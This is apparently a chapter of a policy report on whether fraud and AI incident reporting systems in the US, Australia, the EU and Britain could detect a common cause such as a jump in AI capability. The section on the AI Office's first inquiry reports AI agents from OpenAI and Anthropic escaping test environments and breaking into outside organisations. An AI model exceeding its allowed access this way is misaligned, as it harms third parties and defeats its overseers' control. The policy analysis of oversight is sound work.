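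- a bill that Senator Katie Britt introduced on 18 November 2026 would create a scam prevention office in the White House.

The office proposed in Britt's bill would write a "lexicon of fraud" so that federal law enforcement agencies use the same terms (Schoeff, 2026, *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud*). It would also involve telephone and technology companies. The lexicon may be the most valuable part of any of these bills for noticing a capability jump, if it describes how thieves deceived their victims as well as what they stole. A single website would help too, but mainly because everybody would answer the same questions. In November, it was unclear whether the Senate would vote on Britt's bill before the end of the year.

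### Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre

Australia has done much of what GAO recommends. Its National Anti-Scam Centre, part of the competition and consumer regulator, opened in July 2023. Through it, government agencies, the police, industry and consumer groups share data about scams and work together to disrupt them. Bagdoyan told Congress that the Australian government credits the centre with a 13.1% fall in reported losses between 2022 and 2023.

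Losses fell from about A$3.1 billion to A$2.7 billion. The centre's later figures show a further fall of 25.9% in 2024, to about A$2.0 billion, but losses that American consumers reported to the FTC rose by about a quarter that year, to more than $12 billion. Australia can also combine reports from several bodies into one national figure, which is useful.

It is much less certain that the centre caused the first fall. It existed for only half of 2023. Losses had risen by about 80% in 2022, so some fall would be unsurprising even if the government had done nothing. Banks and telephone companies were also introducing their own measures, such as delaying risky payments and blocking calls.

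A drop in people's willingness to report scams does not explain the 2023 fall in losses well, because the number of reports rose by almost a fifth that year. It is a more plausible explanation for 2024, when reports also fell by nearly a fifth. In one respect, the 2024 fall in losses is better evidence that the centre worked, because the centre operated for the whole year. But the government was by then preparing a law to make banks, telephone companies and online platforms responsible for preventing scams. Firms could see the law coming and may have improved their defences because of it.

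A more convincing test would compare banks that joined the centre's data sharing at different times. If losses fell at each bank soon after it joined, but not at banks that had yet to join, that would be strong evidence that data sharing reduced losses.

Even if the published fall in losses were proven, it would not show whether the centre can notice a common cause. The centre could reduce losses just by passing on the addresses of known scam websites faster, which is worth doing, but at least one member must already have found each site. To detect the March update, somebody at the centre would have to connect impersonations reported by banks, clinics and telephone companies, even though they had no caller, website or bank account in common.

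### Who receives reports in the EU

The EU has the most complete system for reporting AI incidents, at least on paper. Wei and Heim found that only China and the EU had adopted compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report incidents, and Article 73 sets a separate reporting rule for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that ranks job applicants, assesses people's credit or helps run critical infrastructure.

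Article 73 of the EU AI Act has almost exactly the same purpose as a joint reporting body would. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an "early warning system" that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. An AI system's provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if somebody has died, or two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The report goes to a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks products on sale. That authority must immediately tell the Commission, even if it takes no action itself.

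An EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed part of this in 2026. The table shows the main routes for reports under the amended Act.

| What fails | Who receives the report first | Who hears next |
|---|---|---|
| Most high-risk systems | The authority in the country where the incident happened | The Commission |
| A high-risk system that a bank provides as part of its financial services | The bank's national supervisor | The Commission |
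| A high-risk system in a medical device | A national authority chosen for the purpose, and only for infringements of fundamental rights | The Commission |
| A high-risk system made by the developer of the model inside it, with some exceptions | The AI Office | The authority in the country where the provider is based |
| One of the most powerful general-purpose models | The AI Office | National authorities, as appropriate |

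Sector regulators therefore have a role in the joined system, which answers a common objection to a central AI body. The financial supervisor remains responsible for a bank's AI, and data protection authorities can supervise AI that the police use. A bank supervisor should also tell the European Central Bank about anything relevant to the ECB's work.

As the fourth row shows, the AI Office now has sole authority over many systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert dates this new power to 2 August 2026. It makes related incidents easier to connect. If a developer's own products failed in five countries, the reports would go to one office instead of five, and that office also supervises the model.

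But the new rule may leave out the authority in the country where the harm happened. It requires the AI Office to pass relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American developer has its representative in Ireland and its product injures somebody in Portugal, the rule requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but not the Portuguese one. Under the ordinary rule, the Portuguese authority would have been informed first.

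The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains that under the Omnibus, national authorities rather than the AI Office keep responsibility in certain cases where a sector has its own supervision. The limits on reporting under Article 73 matter more for detection. A provider that already has equivalent duties under another EU law has to report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73, and the same limit applies to medical devices.

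This avoids duplicate reports, but it also removes some of the evidence. Imagine three high-risk products from different companies, all built on the same general-purpose model. An update makes the model handle foreign names badly:

- a hiring tool in Poland rejects applicants who have them, and the Polish authority tells the Commission;
- a Spanish bank's credit system refuses such customers loans, and the Commission hears about that from the bank's supervisor;
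- a German medical device mixes up two patients' records, and one of them gets a dangerous dose.

The manufacturer would report the injury under the rules for medical devices. The case would enter the AI Act's system only if somebody also recognised a fundamental rights problem. The Commission would have two of the three clues and would still have to find out that the products shared a model. The exemption is convenient for manufacturers, but the sector regulator should at least send a copy of the report when AI may have contributed to a death or injury.

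The March frauds would go unreported under Article 73 even without this exemption, because a thief's voice tool is not a high-risk system and criminals would be very unlikely to report their own incidents.

Response times also vary. An authority that cannot complete an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office, which must reply within 30 days. If the authority suspects that a system under the AI Office's control breaks the law, the AI Office may take four months to say whether it will act. The 30-day deadline might be just short enough for a change that spreads in five weeks.

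Most of this is still untested because the Omnibus also postponed the obligations on high-risk systems. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, these obligations will apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 73 is unlikely to produce many reports before those dates.

A separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would create a single entry point for cybersecurity reports. A firm would report an incident once, and the system would send the information to every authority entitled to it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* calls this "report once, share many". The law firm Taylor Wessing lists six sets of rules that the entry point would cover, including the GDPR and DORA. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* notes that the proposal does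 not yet include AI incidents.

The single entry point could make reports easier to compare, since they would arrive through the same platform. But each authority would still receive its own reports. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which would run the platform, would need the authority and staff to look across all the reports before it could notice any risks in them.

### The AI Office's first inquiry

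OpenAI sent the AI Office an important report in 2026, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The office's handling of the case gives some idea of how it may use future reports.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. Three weeks later it sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said that Brussels could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that the AI Office had asked companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

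The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and the intrusions by Anthropic's AI at three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Office had found the documents that both companies volunteered insufficient. It was sensible not to rely only on the developers' own accounts, particularly as OpenAI had taken a month to tell Australia about a similar intrusion.

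Whether the companies had to report at all is disputed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, with some arguing that an exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the AI Office would have to rely on developers to volunteer reports about models still in the laboratory, where a jump in ability first appears.

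The AI Office had not discovered a common cause here. Both companies already knew about their own incidents and had made them public, but the AI Office was better placed than either to look for a common cause. OpenAI and Anthropic could each examine their own test environments, while the AI Office could ask both for records and check whether the same weakness in how laboratories test agents had allowed both escapes. A hospital regulator or a bank supervisor would have had neither the records nor the authority to ask for them.

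The AI Office has also started to look at capabilities and incidents together. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office presented a review of technological developments at a meeting of the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November. The review covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. This is close to the composite picture that Schwab and colleagues could not find anyone responsible for, although they were looking for written duties and this was a presentation.

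The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model that it suspects of posing a serious risk, even if no incident has occurred. A board of national representatives then gives its opinion. A jump like the one from 4 successful voice imitations to 70 could in principle justify an alert before any customer lost money, but the scientists would first need a way to find out about the test.

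### Britain's regulators' forum

Britain relies more on regulators talking to each other. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The forum covers three of the four fields in the March example, but the medical regulator is not a member, so the clinic's calls would have to reach it some other way.

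The forum is voluntary and has no regulatory powers of its own. Its members have used it to study new technology, plan joint work and give companies coordinated advice when a product falls under several regulators. It does not collect incident reports from firms, so it relies on officials to raise a wider pattern at a meeting if they already suspect one.

The response to Claude Mythos gives a rough idea of its limits. Three members publicly addressed the same change in AI in separate documents over more than three weeks, and nothing in those documents suggests that they learned of the change by sharing information. Each member had different firms to advise, though, and they may well have talked privately throughout.

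### A common cause found in banks' reports

FinCEN's study of cryptocurrency investment scams, which pooled reports from within finance, is the best example of sharing that revealed something the contributors had missed. It combined the phases of the scams that individual institutions had seen separately. A bank might have seen a customer send money to a cryptocurrency exchange, while the exchange saw the same money leave for an unknown account. Each report was accurate, but the method became clear only when somebody read them together. FinCEN's student aid alert similarly linked what colleges and banks had seen.

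FinCEN had several advantages over Sentinel. It received every report on the same form, had a legal right to read them all, and had given banks a search term for the scam. It also didn't have to persuade 46 contributors to change their categories. This is a reason to start a joint body with a few common questions and one office that can read every answer, even if that means fewer contributors.

Health-ISAC's forecast that hacking tools like Mythos would spread is a weaker example, because the centre was responding to a developer's announcement rather than to a pattern in hospitals' reports.

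FinCEN's success also has limits that matter for AI. The common cause was a scam method rather than a new ability in a model, and the analysis appeared three years after FinCEN introduced the search term. Clinics and telephone companies would still have to wait for FinCEN to publish a warning.
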